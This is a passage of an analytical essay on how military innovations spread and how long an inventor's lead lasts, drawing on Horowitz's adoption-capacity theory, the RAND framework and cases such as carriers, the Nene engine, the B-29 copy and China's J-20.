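Incumbents also have advantages. They usually have more money, more shipyards or factories, and more experience of running large forces, so they can let a rival go first and then overtake it. The Royal Navy came close to making this its policy in 1858, when its chief designer, Sir Baldwin Walker, advised that Britain, with so large a fleet, should avoid costly new types of warship until foreign navies made them necessary. France launched the first seagoing ironclad, Gloire, the next year, and Britain launched Warrior, a larger ship with an iron hull, at the end of 1860. Krepinevich credits the British recovery to a strong economy, a financial system that could draw on it, and a freedom to concentrate on the navy that France, as a continental power, lacked.

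Incumbents can even move first. When Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, it devalued its own older battleships along with everyone else's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval expansion, was alarmed that Germany needed four years to offset part of the British lead.

The Royal Navy probably adopted ironclads and dreadnoughts more easily than carriers because those ships kept captains and gunnery officers at the centre of the fleet, while carriers put pilots there. If so, an incumbent's money is most useful when a new weapon suits its officers' existing careers. Britain was also much poorer after 1918 than in 1860, so the comparison can't prove this.

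Military spending also takes time to produce results. France had eight months between the German invasion of Poland and the attack in the west, but its heavy armoured divisions were still new when the attack came. Developing doctrine costs less than building weapons. Rosen found that innovation is no harder in lean years than in prosperous ones, according to a reviewer of his book quoted on De Gruyter Brill's website. Seeckt's army, which worked out much of its doctrine without tanks, supports this finding.

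### The motives compared

The table compares the motives across eight cases from 1919 to 1942. The entries are rough judgements, and those about enemies apply to the military service concerned.

| Case | Recent defeat | Revisionist aims | One main enemy | Incumbent | Used the weapon well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, tanks | Yes | Yes | Largely | No | Yes |
| Japan, carriers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
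| United States, carriers | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, air defence | No | No | From about 1934 | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, carriers | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Britain, tanks | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| France, tanks | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Italy, tanks | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Defeat appears only in the German row, so among these cases it can explain only Germany's success. Prussia and Egypt show that defeat can make other states better exploiters too, but Austria and France after 1871 show that it does not do so reliably. Ambition fits Germany and Japan, but it also fits Italy, which was not a clear success, and the United States and Britain succeeded without it. Incumbents did somewhat worse than the rest, with two clear successes in five cases compared with two in three, but reclassifying a single case would change that.

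All four clear successes had one main enemy, and three of the other four cases did not. But eight well-known cases, three of them British, can't yield reliable odds. The wider literature doesn't help much, because Isaacson and colleagues tested their indicators on only three cases, all successes, and Kuo complains that scholars hardly ever study innovations that made a military worse. A researcher who looks only at successes will find motives in all of them, but can't tell how many unsuccessful states had the same motives.

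A government also can't always choose to have a single enemy. The United States and Japan could plan for one naval war because of their locations and possessions. Britain had possessions on every inhabited continent and would have had to give some up to simplify its planning.

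## What does a military need in order to use a new weapon well?

A military can buy modern weapons in quantity and still fight badly with them. In 1990 Iraq had a large stock of tanks, self-propelled guns, attack helicopters, drones and night-vision equipment, and many people expected heavy casualties among the forces sent to free Kuwait. The Iraqi army proved far less capable than its inventory suggested. Isaacson and colleagues blame weaknesses in doctrine, tactics, intelligence, night training and maintenance that had already shown in Iraq's eight-year war with Iran.

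Adoption-capacity theory is the best-known account of what a military needs to use a new weapon well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. He mostly assumes that states want to adopt the innovation and tries to explain which ones can.

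### Money and the ability to change

Horowitz calls the first requirement financial intensity. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit of hardware and is lower when the technology also has civilian uses.

The second requirement is organisational capital, the stock of doctrine, education and training that a military can draw on when warfare changes. It is much harder to observe than money. Horowitz uses three indicators of it, according to a *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies.

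Critical task focus is how narrowly a military defines its job, which he judges from its internal documents. The US Marines define theirs broadly, so they should adopt innovations more easily than the US Army. In Vietnam, the Army treated overwhelming firepower almost as an end in itself and measured success by body counts, which made counterinsurgency hard to adopt.

Experimentation is the effort a military puts into trying out disruptive ideas, which Horowitz measures from budgets. Organisational age is the number of years since the state last changed its regime or lost a major war. The older the organisation, the more people have a stake in its present methods and the power to block new ones. Horowitz therefore assumes that defeat resets a military's organisational age, a stronger claim than the mixed record of defeated armies supports. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition,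 and the Balance of Power*, he also asks whether the innovation threatens the standing of an elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

He estimates how much organisational capital an innovation demands by looking at the organisation that used it first. Other states then compare what they have with what they would need. They can adopt the innovation, try to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral.

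### Four combinations

An innovation should spread more slowly when either requirement is higher. High costs favour states that are already rich. Heavy organisational demands often hurt those states, because their bureaucracies are large and slow to change. Such demands also make the first mover's advantage last longer. The table applies these rules to each combination.

| What adoption requires | Speed of spread | First mover's advantage | Who gains | Horowitz's case |
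|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cost, major reorganisation | Slowest | Long | Rich states that can also reorganise | Carrier warfare |
| High cost, little reorganisation | Slow, mainly for lack of money | Shorter | Rich states | Nuclear weapons |
| Low cost, major reorganisation | Slow among established organisations | Long | Small or young organisations | Suicide bombing |
| Low cost, little reorganisation | Fastest | Short | Most states, at the leader's expense | None |

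His fourth case, the battleship, falls in the middle on both requirements.

Nuclear weapons belong in the second row, even though building one is a huge undertaking, because even a crude bomb changes how other states behave, and its owner need not rebuild its army around it. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, as reviewed in Strategic Studies Quarterly, adds that a state can pay gradually for a nuclear programme but not for a carrier fleet, and that the cost of a nuclear programme has fallen as more scientists have learned the work.

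### Carriers and mortars

Carrier warfare is costly and disruptive. A navy needs ships, aircraft, pilots, deck crews, escorts and a doctrine for making them work together. Horowitz finds that after 1945 more navies acquired carriers than learned to fight with them. Because of the price, most naval powers left the competition, relied on an alliance with the United States, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers instead. The theory predicts this pattern for the top row of the table.

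Horowitz predicts a long advantage for the first mover, by which he means the state that first shows what an innovation can do in full. For carriers, that means the navies that used them as mobile airfields. His first mover is closer to an exploiter than to an inventor, so his theory can be right even though Britain invented the carrier and lost its lead within about twenty years. It does not imply that an inventor will keep its lead.

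The evidence from carriers is also weaker than it looks, because Horowitz sets a very high standard for successful adoption. The Yale reviewer objects that only a navy with the largest type of carrier and a full group of escorts seems to qualify, which leaves the United States almost alone. France's smaller Charles de Gaulle, which launches aircraft by catapult, apparently does not count. If France had counted as a partial success, the United States would look less exceptional.

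The Stokes-Brandt mortar, a British trench weapon of 1915 that a French firm later refined, was cheap and easy for an army to adopt. Paraguay bought it for the Chaco War of 1932–35, against Bolivia, over a dry lowland between the two countries. Bolivia had nearly three times the population and mobilised about 400,000 men to Paraguay's 140,000. It also had oil revenue, German advisers, tanks, control of the air and far more artillery.

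Paraguay put many of its mortars on trucks and used them to support small infantry units of about a hundred men. The units attacked Bolivian supply lines separately and joined forces when they found an isolated part of the Bolivian army. Bolivia lost the whole territory and had about 80,000 dead, against 50,000 for Paraguay.

The theory correctly predicts that a small country deep in debt could obtain the mortar and use it without much trouble. It also predicts that such a weapon gives only a brief advantage, yet Paraguay kept its advantage to the end of the war. Isaacson and colleagues attribute this to Bolivian officers, who knew about the purchase and even protested against it, but assumed that Paraguay had bought mortars because it could afford nothing better. Adoption capacity limited what Bolivia could copy, but its officers also had to see something worth copying. The tactics were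 also harder to absorb than the weapon, because Bolivia would have had to break up its divisions to fight in the same way.

### The test on terrorist groups

Horowitz's main statistical test uses terrorist groups because suicide bombing almost completely separates his two requirements, money and organizational change. A bomb cost about $150 by one often-quoted estimate, so lack of money kept no group out. But a group had to change how it recruited and trained, and accept losing members in every attack.

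In the book and in an article, *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), he tested whether a group's organisational age predicted its use of suicide bombing. From a database of 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006, he kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. He counted age as the years from a group's founding to 2006, so the Provisional IRA, formed in 1969, has an age of 37, and Hamas, formed in 1988, has an age of 18.

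He used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome. With age as the only factor, the coefficient was −0.066 (standard error 0.016), so each extra year lowered the odds of adoption by about 6 per cent (*e*^−0.066 ≈ 0.94). After he controlled for the group's motives, location and links to al-Qaeda, the coefficient was −0.048, or about 5 per cent a year, and remained statistically significant.

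The effect of age came almost entirely from religious groups. A religious group had a 50 to 60 per cent chance of adopting in its first five years, but the chance fell to 27 per cent at fifteen years, 15 per cent at twenty-two, and below 1 per cent at fifty-one. For other groups it never exceeded 7.5 per cent, and age made no significant difference. A strong link to al-Qaeda also multiplied the odds of adopting by about 6.5. Al-Qaeda itself had sent men to learn from Hezbollah before bombing two American embassies in 1998.

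The older groups fit this pattern. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted the tactic. Fatah, the leading Palestinian faction, adopted it almost two decades after its introduction, according to FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), and did so when it created a new unit, the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades.

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the data and concluded, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), that this case doesn't support the theory. Their main objection, repeated in *Authors' Response* (2015), is to the age variable. A group that formed in 1983 and disbanded a year later scores 23, while one that formed in 2005 and lasted just as long scores 1. The variable therefore records when a group began and is a poor measure of how bureaucratic it became. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the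 attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have been flexible because they were young, or their founders may have wanted to use the tactic from the start.

Gilli and Gilli also argue that Horowitz treats every group that didn't adopt suicide attacks as unable to do so. They added a rough measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, reasoning that groups facing a well-protected enemy have more use for suicide attacks. With this measure included, the organisational variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models.

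Horowitz replied that the important question is whether a group formed before or after suicide bombing appeared, which his variable does capture. He ran new tests that accounted for when each group was last active and excluded groups that had ended before 1987. He also pointed out that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of armoured vehicles is a poor measure of incentive.

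His objection to the armoured-vehicle measure is good, but his reply about age doesn't solve the problem. A group that formed after 1981 was both younger and more exposed to other groups' suicide attacks, and his data can't separate the two effects. The test shows that older groups rarely took up the tactic, but it doesn't show why.

It also can't test the theory's claim about defeat. Horowitz notes that a defeated terrorist group usually disappears, so he never resets a group's age after a defeat. The evidence on whether a lost war makes a national army more flexible therefore still comes from historical cases. Gilli and Gilli don't reject the general idea, since they found in separate work that organisational difficulties slow the spread of drone warfare.

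### The RAND framework

Isaacson and colleagues wrote their 1999 briefing to help American intelligence analysts predict which foreign militaries would innovate successfully, and they arranged their indicators as a sequence of questions.

An analyst first asks whether the state has a reason to change, such as a serious external threat, revisionist aims, or fewer resources than its enemy. The analyst then asks whether society is cohesive enough to supply the people and money, and whether the military has the senior champions and open career paths that Rosen also emphasises. Success means getting the most combat power out of the available resources, whether or not the state wins the war.

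In Horowitz's theory a lack of money is a barrier, while in the RAND framework it is a reason to innovate. North Vietnam couldn't match American air power, so it stored repair materials every few miles along its supply route to the south, scattered its fuel in small drums, and assigned 97,000 people to full-time road repair. The two views are compatible, because a poor state that can't afford expensive innovations has more reason to look for cheap ones. But an analyst who used only Horowitz's theory might dismiss a poor opponent too early, as Bolivia did.

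The researchers admit that their indicators can't predict success on their own, because what a military needs depends on its strategy. Paraguay's plan needed only trucks, mortars and some retraining. Even with the same champions and cohesive society, it would probably have failed at a plan that needed tanks and aircraft. Analysts therefore have to infer an opponent's strategy from evidence such as its doctrinal writings, foreign training, equipment and exercises. Bolivia, for example, knew that Paraguayan officers had trained in France and Russia, whose armies had recent experience of irregular warfare, and that Paraguay had not fortified the river it would have needed for a static defence.

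All of this is easier to see in hindsight. The framework also rests on only three cases, Israel, North Vietnam and Paraguay, and all three were successes.

### Can anyone measure capacity in advance?

The most serious objection to adoption-capacity theory is that it may be circular. The Yale reviewer complains that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capital, which tempts analysts to conclude that a state had enough of it because it succeeded. Horowitz saw this danger, and in his article he insists on measuring an organisation's capacity in the period just before the innovation appears.

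The armies and navies of 1920 are a rough test of this rule. By Horowitz's definition, the German army was about two years old, since Germany had just lost a war and its monarchy. The French army was about fifty, and the British and American forces were well over a hundred. Age correctly singles out Germany, but it doesn't explain why the American navy did so much better with carriers than the British one.

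Experimentation better explains the outcome with carriers, which the Americans tested in annual exercises that the Royal Navy did not match, but it does not explain the outcome with tanks. Britain ran the pioneering tank trials and learned little from them. A military's budget shows how much it spends on trials, but not whether its officers are willing to learn from them.

Horowitz might answer that he never meant any one indicator to work alone. But using three indicators has the same weakness as using Krepinevich's four elements, because in hindsight at least one will usually fit the outcome. The Yale reviewer also questions what age measures, because an old organisation may have survived by adapting well.

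The theory is also hard to use for forecasting. Horowitz estimates an innovation's organisational demands from its first successful user, so nobody can estimate that half of the calculation until someone has used the innovation successfully. He accepts that his theory needs adapting before anyone can apply it to artificial intelligence, which has not yet settled into a particular way of fighting.

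Four innovations are also a small sample, although he chose them to differ in cost and in organisational demands. None is both cheap and easy to absorb, so his cases do not test one of the four predictions.

Other critics stress motives. The Yale reviewer points out that North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, got nuclear weapons because it wanted them enough, while South Korea, which was much richer, gave up its programme once it could rely on American protection. Horowitz replies that motives may explain who tries but not who succeeds, and that scholars often infer how threatened a state feels from the weapons it acquires, which is also circular. North Korea also fits his theory better than it seems to, since he expects the cost of a bomb to fall over time and allows a state to pay for it gradually. South Korea's decision is better evidence for the critics. The theory allows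 a state to rely on allies instead of adopting a weapon, but the American guarantee changed while South Korea's capacity did not.

Culture is the hardest factor to identify reliably. Horowitz's complaint about circularity also applies here, because it is easy to infer a cautious culture from the cautious behaviour it is supposed to explain. Isaacson and colleagues left culture out of their framework because they judged that it had little predictive power. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* tries to avoid the circularity by using collectivism, a trait that scholars of culture had already established, to explain which terrorist groups adopted suicide bombing.

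That is a better approach than inferring culture from the outcome, but a national trait can't explain differences between services of the same country. The RAF and the British army recruited from the same society and handled radar very differently. Explaining that difference would require a measure of each service's own culture, based on evidence that predates the radar sets.

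## How much do purchase, capture and espionage shorten a follower's lag?

Buying, capturing or stealing a weapon has usually saved followers between a few months and a few years. The saving has been largest for states that were already close to building the weapon themselves, because they mostly got a design from the inventor, and most followers lack more than a design.

A follower's lag runs from when the leading state has a weapon to when the follower can fight with it. The follower has to learn that the weapon is possible, learn its design, become able to make it and become able to use it. These four steps can overlap. German officers practised with dummy tanks years before German factories delivered real ones.

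The first part of the lag, learning that a technology is feasible, is usually short. As Brow points out, every other state learns this as soon as one state uses the technology. A spy can therefore shorten this part only before the weapon is used. The table roughly shows what purchase, capture and espionage each supply.

| Channel | Knowing it is possible | Knowing the design | Being able to make it | Being able to use it |
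|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing it in action | Yes | A little | No | A little |
| Purchase | Yes | Yes | If the deal includes a licence, tools or engineers | If the deal includes instructors |
| Capture | Yes | Mostly, by taking it apart | No | A little |
| Espionage | Yes, even before first use | Yes | Partly | A little |

### Japan's British teachers

Japan got help from Britain with all four parts. In 1921 its government asked for a naval air mission. The Admiralty was reluctant, and Britain refused several times before sending an unofficial party under William Forbes-Sempill, a former RAF officer. The RAF Museum's *British Aircraft Mission Attached to the Imperial Japanese Naval Air Service, 1921* describes 30 instructors, plus support staff, who taught every aspect of naval flying, including taking off from platforms on gun turrets.

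The Sempill mission stayed in Japan for 18 months. It brought more than a hundred aircraft of twenty types, along with plans of the carriers Argus and Hermes, and trained Japanese pilots in torpedo attack and deck landing. The British firm Gloster sold the Japanese navy 50 Sparrowhawk fighters, and a Japanese naval yard assembled another 40. Mitsubishi hired Herbert Smith, who had designed fighters for Sopwith, to design carrier aircraft. In February 1923 a British pilot flying one of Smith's aircraft made the first landing on the carrier Hosho. Japan had gone from no carrier experience to a working carrier in under two years, and its prime minister called Sempill's work "almost epoch-making".

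The Japanese also picked up British limitations, including the slow method of clearing the deck between landings, and followed the British model for most of the 1920s. The mission saved them time on basic skills, but they had to develop the massed carrier force of 1941 themselves because the Royal Navy had not worked out that way of fighting.

Sempill passed secrets to Japan after he came home. British intelligence was watching him by 1922, and he later admitted breaking the Official Secrets Act by discussing a secret flying boat. The government did not prosecute, partly because a trial would have revealed that Britain was reading Japanese codes. In the 1930s he worked for Mitsubishi, and in 1939 the Admiralty gave him a post with access to information on its newest aircraft. He had to leave in 1941. These leaks probably mattered much less than the mission. By the late 1930s Japan was designing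 good naval aircraft, and the Fleet Air Arm, with its Swordfish biplanes, had few aircraft worth copying.

### Soviet tanks and the school at Kama

In 1930 a Red Army purchasing commission toured Western manufacturers. In Britain it bought 15 light tanks from Vickers, of a model the British army had turned down, and a licence to produce them. Soviet factories began making their version, the T-26, in 1931 and eventually built more than 10,000.

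In the United States, the Soviet commission bought two turretless tanks from J. Walter Christie, an inventor whose large wheels and long springs let a tank cross rough ground at high speed. The US Army had bought only a handful of his tanks. Christie shipped the two tanks to the Soviet Union labelled as tractors. Soviet engineers turned them into the BT series of fast tanks, which went into production within about two years, and later used Christie's suspension on the T-34.

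These purchases shortened the second and third parts of the lag. Tanks in 1930 were simple enough for a country with new tractor factories to build, though many of its early ones were unreliable.

The secret tank school at Kama, near Kazan, where Germany tested its prototypes, shortened the time needed to learn to use tanks, mainly for Germany. German officers trained there between 1929 and 1933, and in return Soviet officers could attend the courses and study the German machines. Only a few dozen Germans attended, but they included future instructors, and they gained experience with real tanks before Germany was producing any.

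The Red Army kept its tank designs more easily than its ability to use them. It formed large mechanised corps in 1932, before Germany formed its panzer divisions. Stalin's purges of 1937–38 then killed many of the officers who understood these formations, and the army broke up its tank corps in 1939. In 1941 it had more tanks than Germany but lost most of them within months.

### The Nene engine, the B-29 and the bomb

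In 1946 the British government was short of money and still hoped for good relations with Moscow, so it let Rolls-Royce sell jet engines to the Soviet Union. The Soviets bought 55, including 25 Nenes, which were among the most powerful jet engines in the world. They copied the Nene without a licence, although their metallurgists first had to reproduce the heat-resistant alloy in its turbine blades. The MiG-15 fighter first flew, with a Nene engine, in December 1947. In Korea, from November 1950, it outclassed the UN forces' straight-winged jets, including the Australian air force's British-built Meteors.

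Britain's sale of Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union supplied the one component the MiG-15 lacked. Soviet designers had drawn up the airframe with help from captured German research on swept wings, and other Soviet engineers were already working on jet engines. They would probably have had a good enough engine eventually, so the sale saved time, but any figure for how much is a guess. The US Navy also saved time by using the British design. Its Panther jets, which shot down a MiG-15 in November 1950, flew on a Nene built under licence in America.

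Capture helped the Soviet Union build the Tu-4 bomber, a copy of the American B-29. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union, then neutral in the war with Japan, kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. His engineers took one apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. Because Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses, the engineers had to recalculate the strength of the aircraft's skin.

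The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew in May 1947, just under two years after Stalin ordered it. Boeing had taken about 28 months from submitting its design to the first flight, so by this measure copying saved only about five months. That understates the benefit, because Soviet industry had never built anything like a B-29 and could not have matched Boeing's pace with its own design. It also had to master new materials and electronics to copy the aircraft faithfully. But the Tu-4 entered service in 1949, five years after the B-29, and by then the Americans were already testing jet bombers.

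Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, used a close copy. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. It still had to mine uranium and make plutonium in reactors.

### What the Eastern bloc's spies gained

By the 1970s the Soviet Union was collecting Western technology on a large scale. The CIA's study *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) estimated that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western equipment and documents in the early 1980s. Soviet collectors met about a third of the requests they received each year. The number of projects that benefited is a poor measure of how much time each one saved. The CIA was also writing for a government that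 wanted stricter export controls.

East Germany provides better evidence, because its foreign intelligence service recorded what it received. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses a database of that material from 1970 to 1989 to compare the flow of information with the productivity gap between the two Germanies, sector by sector. According to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, the database contains 189,725 pieces of information, each with its date of receipt and the code name of its source.

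ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of stolen information reduced the productivity gap between East and West Germany by 7.3 percentage points. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that, without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War.

ITIF (2020), summarising an earlier version of the study, puts the cost of East Germany's espionage at €11 million and the benefit at €5.8 billion. It also reports that West German productivity was still 3.6 times East Germany's at the end. Applying the 2020 estimate to that ratio gives about 4.2 without espionage, so two decades of successful spying narrowed the gap but left most of it in place.

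The gains came mainly from a few high-quality pieces of information, and they were especially large in sectors where East Germany was already closer to the West German frontier. If the same holds for weapons, espionage helps a close competitor more than a distant one. However, the study covers industrial productivity, and a partial improvement is more useful in a factory than in a fighter whose engine is still unreliable.

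### Has copying become harder?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become too complex to copy as easily as in the early twentieth century. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 needs 5.6 million. Adding parts also adds ways for them to interfere with one another.

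An imitator therefore needs more of what the Gillis call absorptive capacity: laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. In the First World War Rolls-Royce, a car maker, produced a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Military engines now require machine tools more precise than any commercial firm uses. According to the Gillis, Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviets solved this in the early 1980s by buying better machines from a subsidiary of Toshiba, in breach of Western export rules.

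Much of the knowledge is also tacit: people acquire it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. It is spread across thousands of engineers, so one spy or defector can carry off only a fraction. Even the inventor can lose it, as the United States did with a material for its nuclear warheads codenamed Fogbank. When it needed to make more, it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

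The Gillis test their argument on two rising powers. One was Germany, which copied the battleship Dreadnought in three to five years, although Admiral Tirpitz had at first ignored intelligence about the ship and held back research on turbines. At Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets.

China had much more help with stealth fighters. Its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth aircraft. It also obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it received Russian training in assembling fighters. Yet its J-20, begun in the late 1990s, entered service only in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. The Gillis judged the J-20 inferior in stealth, engines and probably software. China had spent about $22 billion on military aircraft engines between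 2010 and 2015 but was still using stopgap engines. The engines in an earlier fighter it had copied from Russia reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original.

Imitation also saved China little money. The Gillis cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, a saving of 16 to 30 per cent on an inferior aircraft. Both programmes took about twenty years.

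One can read the same facts more favourably to China. In the 1990s its own industry could build only fighters based on Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. Twenty years later it had a stealth fighter in service, the J-20, though a flawed one. The United States was the only other country that had put one into service. Copying was slow and expensive, but China still closed much of a very wide gap.

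The political scientist Robert Farley points out in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the Dreadnought combined existing technologies, and that Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun battleship first, whereas stealth required new research. The Gillis may therefore have compared an easy kind of copying with a hard kind, which would be weak evidence about whether copying has become harder over time. Farley suggests that precision-guided weapons are a better modern equivalent of the Dreadnought, and China seems to have mastered those more successfully than stealth. Missiles have also spread to many countries.

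The Gillis reply in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that every subsystem of a modern fighter must be nearly perfect. A 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure, for example, is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft. This defends their point about fighters well, but it doesn't answer the point about missiles, and they had already accepted that some missiles are comparatively cheap and unsophisticated. Their theory is better supported for the most complex weapons than for weapons in general.

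Farley also thinks they pay too little attention to the arms trade, since legal sales with industrial cooperation may spread technology better than hacking does. The Soviet purchases of tanks and engines support his view. The Chinese case is mixed, because China learned from Russian licences and training to assemble a modern fighter but not to make a reliable engine for it.

Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, ran a broader test by measuring how often later patents cited earlier ones. He found no significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread, although most scholars had expected military ones to spread more slowly. A citation shows that somebody has learned from a design, which is the part of the lag that the Gillis agree a follower can shorten, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the weapon.

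Events since 2019 have weakened the evidence from China's case. China displayed J-20s with Chinese engines in 2021, and most outside estimates suggest it has now built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits the absorption of foreign technology with most of the Chinese military's current capabilities, though it also lists the difficulty of copying advanced systems as a limit. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (2023) calls China a successful "fast follower" that now leads in several technologies but still has weaknesses in skilled people and some kinds of manufacturing.

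The Gillis claimed only that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time or at a fraction of the cost, which is compatible with its later progress after decades of spending. They also allow that theft can be decisive near the end of a project. In an analysis for The Washington Post, they note that the last 10 per cent of the work on the F-117 took 40 per cent of its cost, so a country that has got that far might need only the method for making one material. This fits the East German finding that spying helped most near the frontier. Stolen designs may therefore become more useful to China as its own industry improves.

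### Which parts apply to software?

Software can remove most of the third part of the lag. A follower that obtains a finished program has both the design and the product, because copying a file requires no alloys, machine tools or experienced workers. Soviet engineers would have had a fleet of B-29s in 1945 if they could have copied the aircraft as easily as a file.

This applies to AI models with two qualifications. A large model needs many advanced chips to run, and a copy doesn't include the experience its makers would use to build the next one, so a follower that only copies will have to keep copying. The modern counterparts of the Nene sale and the wartime spies include model theft, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and chip smuggling.

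Software that controls a particular machine is much harder to transfer. The Gillis cite Chinese media reports that China was still having trouble with the J-20's flight-control software, even with all the American data it had obtained. Such software must fit its aircraft exactly, so another country's code is of limited use without that country's aircraft. For the same reason, the Gillis expect that building AI into weapons will take heavy investment and a lot of trial and error.

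The first part of the lag nearly disappears when a company sells its software to the public, since anyone can see what it does. The last part remains because a military that has a copy of the best model still has to decide which tasks to give it, retrain its staff and learn when to distrust it. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz similarly worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while their government is slow to adopt them, and that China may get the technology later but put it to use faster.

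## How long does an inventor's lead last, and when is it worth having?

France's lead over Britain in armoured warships lasted fourteen months, while the American lead in stealth aircraft lasted more than thirty years. Both figures count the time from one state's first working weapon to its main rival's. This measure is crude because a rival's first ship or bomb rarely makes the two sides equal, so the table includes an alternative end date.

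| Lead | Start | Rival's first | Length | Another possible end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France over Britain, seagoing ironclads | August 1860, Gloire | October 1861, Warrior | 1 year 2 months | February 1864, when Britain had more of them (3½ years) |
| Britain over Germany, all-big-gun battleships | December 1906, Dreadnought | October 1909, Nassau | 2 years 10 months | None before 1914, if one counts ships |
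| United States over Soviet Union, atomic bombs | July 1945, first test | August 1949, first test | 4 years 1 month | Mid-1950s, when Soviet bombers could reach America and return (about 10 years) |
| United States over China, stealth aircraft | October 1983, F-117 | 2017, J-20 | About 33 years | March 1999, when Serbian forces shot down an F-117 (about 15 years) |

The ironclad dates come from the ship lists appended to the naval historian Lambert's *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*. At the end of 1862 France still had six seagoing ironclads to Britain's four, and Britain took the lead only in February 1864, when its seventh entered service. But Lambert thinks the race effectively ended in December 1861, when Napoleon III gave up the power to raise extra money without consulting the French legislature. The start date could also be different, since Sondhaus, in *Ironclad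 Revolution*, begins the era in January 1857, when Napoleon put the designer of Gloire in charge of naval construction.

Germany had four all-big-gun battleships in service by the middle of 1910, so it was no longer defenceless against the new type. It never matched Britain in numbers, and at Jutland in 1916 it had 16 such battleships to Britain's 28.

The 1999 date for stealth is the weakest of the alternatives. The Serbs shot down an F-117 that year with a Soviet-designed missile system from the early 1960s, but it was the only F-117 the Americans lost in combat, and they kept flying the type until 2008. China is also an odd rival to measure against, since the Americans designed the aircraft to get past Soviet defences. Brow treats stealth as the long-lasting advantage and the atomic lead as relatively short.

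### What made these leads longer or shorter

The French lead in ironclads was short mainly because Britain had the larger civilian shipbuilding industry. British merchants had been buying iron ships for years, and Lord Clarence Paget, who spoke for the Admiralty in the House of Commons, told the cabinet in December 1860 that commercial yards could build iron hulls "in almost any numbers". France built most of its ironclads of wood because that was cheap and needed no new yards, but wooden hulls could not carry as much armour and rotted quickly behind it. A military technology's civilian origins therefore shorten the inventor's lead when the follower has the stronger civilian industry, though they would help an inventor whose own industry was stronger.

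Stealth had no civilian market, so a rival could not buy the skills from commercial firms, but the theory was public. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published the mathematics of how edges scatter radio waves, and Lockheed engineers used a translation of his work to design their aircraft in the 1970s. The Pentagon kept the F-117 secret until November 1988, which delayed the need for others to respond. By then the Soviet Union, its intended target, was close to collapse. Russia could not afford to compete in the 1990s, and China's aircraft industry was still far behind. The American lead might have been much shorter if the Soviet Union had still had the money to compete.

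Secrecy did less to protect the American lead in the atomic bomb. German chemists had published the discovery of nuclear fission before the war, and in August 1945 the American government issued a general account of how it had made the weapon. But producing the uranium and plutonium still took enormous plants with no civilian equivalent. Fuchs and other spies probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two, and without them the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A state that plans around its lead may not know how much of it is left.

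Cost has a less predictable effect than Horowitz's theory suggests. He expects expensive weapons to spread slowly, and expense did keep most navies out of the dreadnought race. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal for the new ships, and finished only in the summer of 1914. But an expensive new type can help a rich challenger, because the leader's existing fleet then gives it much less of an advantage. In the simple model in Koyama, Rahman and Sng's *Sea Power* (2017), states choose how much to spend on their navies, and rivals' spending converges as ships become more powerful and more costly. Their draft, which they call preliminary, uses data on more than two dozen navies from 1886 to 1913. They also note that laws meant to preserve Britain's two-power standard, a fleet equal to the next two navies combined, seem to have spurred rivals to build more.

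### Letting the rival go first

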